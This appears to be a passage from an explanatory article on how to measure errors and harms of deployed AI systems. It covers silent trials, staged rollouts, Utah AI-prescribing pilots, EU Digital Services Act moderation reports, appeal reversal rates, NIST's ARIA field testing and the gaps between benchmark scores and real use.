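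The audit is even weaker for small groups. If 2% of the posts are in Maltese, the original sample contains only about 40 of them. Reviewers will also approve the classifier's mistakes if they learned the same misinterpretation of a rule.

### What can each method detect?

| Method | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The classifier scores real inputs, but nobody sees or acts on the scores | Errors on real inputs before they hurt anyone | How staff and users respond to a flag |
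| Staged release | A few people or places get the product first | Common failures, including those in the workflow | Rare failures, and problems for people outside the first stage |
| Random audit | Reviewers check random flagged and unflagged cases | False positives and misses, with a margin of error | Rare errors, and what happened to the people affected |
| Appeals | Affected people ask for a new decision | Wrongful flags, often with an explanation | Errors that people don't notice or don't contest |
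| Incident reports | Users, staff or journalists describe a harm | Severe or unexpected harm, even when the output was correct | How often the harm happens |

A silent trial is useful when a flag can change the outcome it predicts, as a sepsis alert can. The hospital hides the alerts from doctors, then compares them with diagnoses that the alerts didn't influence. But a silent trial can't show whether nurses would ignore the alerts, and someone still has to find out whether patients the model didn't flag had sepsis. Amsterdam also ran a silent trial of its welfare model before the live pilot.

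A staged release shows how people react while the harm is still limited. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind launches products gradually, using trusted testers and running separate tests for a country or language before entering new markets. The paper relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people understand a technology's risks best once it is in wide use, when it is harder to change. Trusted testers may be more patient and better informed than the public, so a smooth first stage can be misleading.

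### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The company Nolla Health is running a one-year pilot in Utah, due to end on 5 October 2027, in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system does more than classify. It uses pictures of the face and clinical information to choose among approved treatments, and then it issues the prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how doctors' review loosens:

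1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them daily.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

The first stage can catch frequent errors but could miss rare ones. If 1% of the system's prescriptions were unsafe, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. From the second stage on, a patient may already be using a cream when the doctor spots the mistake. This risk is easier to accept because the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and a patient can usually stop using a cream. The reviews cover prescriptions that the AI issued, so they may not reveal patients it wrongly turned away.

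Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The clinicians may have agreed with some wrong recommendations, especially if they saw them before making up their own minds.

Another Utah pilot, run by Legion, uses AI to renew prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's rules, the system passes the first stage if doctors agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which allows up to four disagreements, and the second if they agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows up to nine. A system whose decisions doctors reject 3% of the time on average has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second. Legion must also report complaints and adverse health outcomes every month, which could reveal harm that the doctors' reviews missed.

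Nolla's contract with Utah, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. This gives patients who are hurt a reason to come forward.

### What do social media platforms report?

Content moderation has a much larger public record. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use it, which cover the second half of 2025. Some of the platforms' self-reported figures follow.

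| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy can't be exactly 100% if 4% of its removals were wrong and it missed nearly half of the violations. The figure rounds to 100% because almost everything people post is harmless. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and a classifier that never flagged anything would also be 98.9% accurate. The near-zero recall could mean that YouTube's software misses almost all violations, or that YouTube counted violations differently from the other platforms.

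The template doesn't specify how platforms should calculate these numbers. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that a platform could base its accuracy figure on a fresh review of sampled decisions or on the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. The second method costs almost nothing, and the platform can raise its score by granting fewer appeals.

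The reports also make it hard to compare groups of users. The law requires figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Counts in the reports can also differ from those in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, while the database contains about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues found some kind of problem at each of the eight platforms they studied.

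### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Under the DSA, users can appeal moderation decisions to the platform itself. The European Commission announced on 17 February 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*) that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed. This percentage can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone who knows she posted a scam is less likely to appeal than someone who posted a holiday picture.

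In this invented example, each platform reverses a decision only when it was wrong.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 23,000 | 93,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Actual error rate | 5% | 20% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but both have the same reversal rate. Real platforms also reject some valid appeals and grant some invalid ones.

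The number of reversals is more useful than the rate because, as Agarwal and his co-authors at Meta show, it gives a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Platform A reversed 10,000 of its million removals, so at least 1% were wrong. For Platform B, the minimum is 4%. The true figures may be much higher, since any wrongful removals that people didn't appeal would add to them.

A regulator could use the minimum to check a platform's promises. In the Meta team's example, a platform aims for at most 3% of its one million removals to be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of them. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified, for example because staff restored posts out of goodwill. The regulator wouldn't need to wait for the last appeal, since the platform would reach the 3% limit at its 30,000th reversal.

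Confirmed user reports likewise give a minimum number of misses. If users in the audit example had reported 900 real violations instead of 20, the platform would know that the lower end of its interval, 540, was too low.

The method has not yet been tested in practice, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance. The method also can't show that a platform is doing well, because few reversals could mean few mistakes, few appeals, or reviewers who are reluctant to overturn decisions. It gives less protection to groups that appeal less often.

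Independent appeal bodies produce similar numbers that are easy to misread. People in the EU can ask Appeals Centre Europe to review decisions by six platforms, including decisions to leave content up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). In 1,400 of these, it reviewed a platform's decision to leave up content reported as hate speech, and it overturned 70% of those decisions. This is good evidence that the platforms miss hate speech, but users chose which cases to bring, so it doesn't mean that the platforms wrongly dismiss 70% of all such reports.

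The Centre's first report, which covered the period to August 2025, gave an even higher overall figure, more than three-quarters. According to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, this included cases in which the platform never sent the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. A default ruling shows that the platform failed to respond, but it doesn't show that the platform's decision was wrong.

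### Fewer automatic removals at Meta

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. It gave wrongful removals as a reason for the change. In December 2024, it removed less than 1% of the content posted each day, and it thought that one or two in ten of those removals might have been mistakes.

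Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts incorrect removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. This figure is a share of all content, not of removals, so it is not evidence of improvement over an error rate of one removal in ten. If Meta removes just under 1% of content and one in ten of those removals is a mistake, just under 0.1% of all content is removed by mistake. Meta put the total at hundreds of billions of pieces of content, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. According to the same report, false positives rose by more than 100% in late 2025.

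Waiting for user reports should reduce wrongful removals, but it makes misses harder to count. Nobody will report abuse in a private group whose members all enjoy it, for example. Facebook's recall of 52% might partly reflect the new policy, but the earlier EU reports didn't follow the common template, so comparing recall before and after the policy would be unreliable.

In July 2025 the BBC reported on three people whom Instagram had banned after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after journalists took up the cases. Such reports can reveal a severe harm that the appeals process failed to correct, but they can't show how many other people had the same experience.

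If a platform counts errors per decision, wrongly deleting a comment counts the same as wrongly closing an account. Someone who loses an account may also lose years of pictures, contact with relatives and a source of income. If the ban involves an accusation of child abuse, the accusation is itself harmful. Account bans are hard to study even in the EU's database, because more than three-quarters of Meta's entries have the content type "other" and only a further label shows that they concern accounts.

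### Watching people use the product

Appeals and audits examine decisions after they are made. Through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the standards agency NIST is trying to observe harm as people use a system. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines model testing, which checks what the system can do, red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail, and field testing, which studies ordinary use. NIST expects field tests to show what content people actually saw and whether an interaction did good or harm, how often and for whom.

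*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven chatbots for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet and planning a trip. Spoilers stood in for secrets such as private information. The chatbots' rules against giving certain information work like a classifier, because a chatbot could break them by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed.

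The model tests used three to eight fixed questions for each task. Red teamers tried to make the chatbots break the rules, while field testers asked about their own meals, trips and favourite series. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications, where higher scores mean more risk.

| | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
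|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field test, annotators' view | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field test, users' view | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The scores are comparable only within a column. For the trip planner and the television chatbot, the model test gave the lowest risk score, but for the meal planner it gave the highest. A fixed test can therefore also make a product look worse than it seems in use. With so few questions, a couple of bad answers could explain the difference.

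Users of the trip planner saw less risk than the annotators did, perhaps because a traveller can't tell that a landmark is fictional until she tries to visit it. But when NIST asked the annotators whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 initial answers.

The questionnaire also asked how likely people were to cook the meal or take the trip. This is closer to measuring harm, because a recipe with peanuts can only hurt someone if it is cooked. The pilot didn't track what people did afterwards.

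### Does a benchmark score describe the product?

Most safety benchmarks test a model through an API, the connection that software developers use. Most people use a chat page, which may add hidden instructions, filters and web search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two for ChatGPT in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They asked the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, 401 multiple-choice questions through both routes, with and without search, and repeated each question three times. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a broader safety test. The table shows the share of correct answers.

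| | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

A developer who tested only the API without search would expect a score of 88.5% on SafetyBench, but the chat page with search scored 84.4%. On BBQ the difference is six points. The chat page did worse than the API in three of the four comparisons and better in the fourth, so a developer can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount.

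Answers also changed between identical requests. With search on, the chat page gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark. A safety filter that blocks a request once and allows it on the next try gives little protection, although refusals were too rare in this study to show how often this happens. The study covers only one company's model and only users who weren't logged in.

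Even testing a perfect copy of the product would give an average that hides differences between users. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users described in detailed profiles. Health care and finance professionals wrote the profiles, which ranged from people with few problems to people with several at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

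Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable users and between 5 and 6 for users with few problems. Weighting a benchmark by how often people ask each question, as Yu and colleagues do, would not reveal this gap, because it is between users who ask the same question.

Answers still scored lower for vulnerable users when the judge saw the full profile, even if the question mentioned some of the user's circumstances. The researchers tested this by adding up to five facts to each question, chosen either because professionals thought them relevant or because users said they would mention them.

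The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers didn't validate the judge model's ratings against those of human experts, and the model may give lower ratings when it reads about someone's debts and illnesses, whatever the advice. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, so measuring the harm would mean following people who do and comparing them with similar people who got their advice elsewhere.
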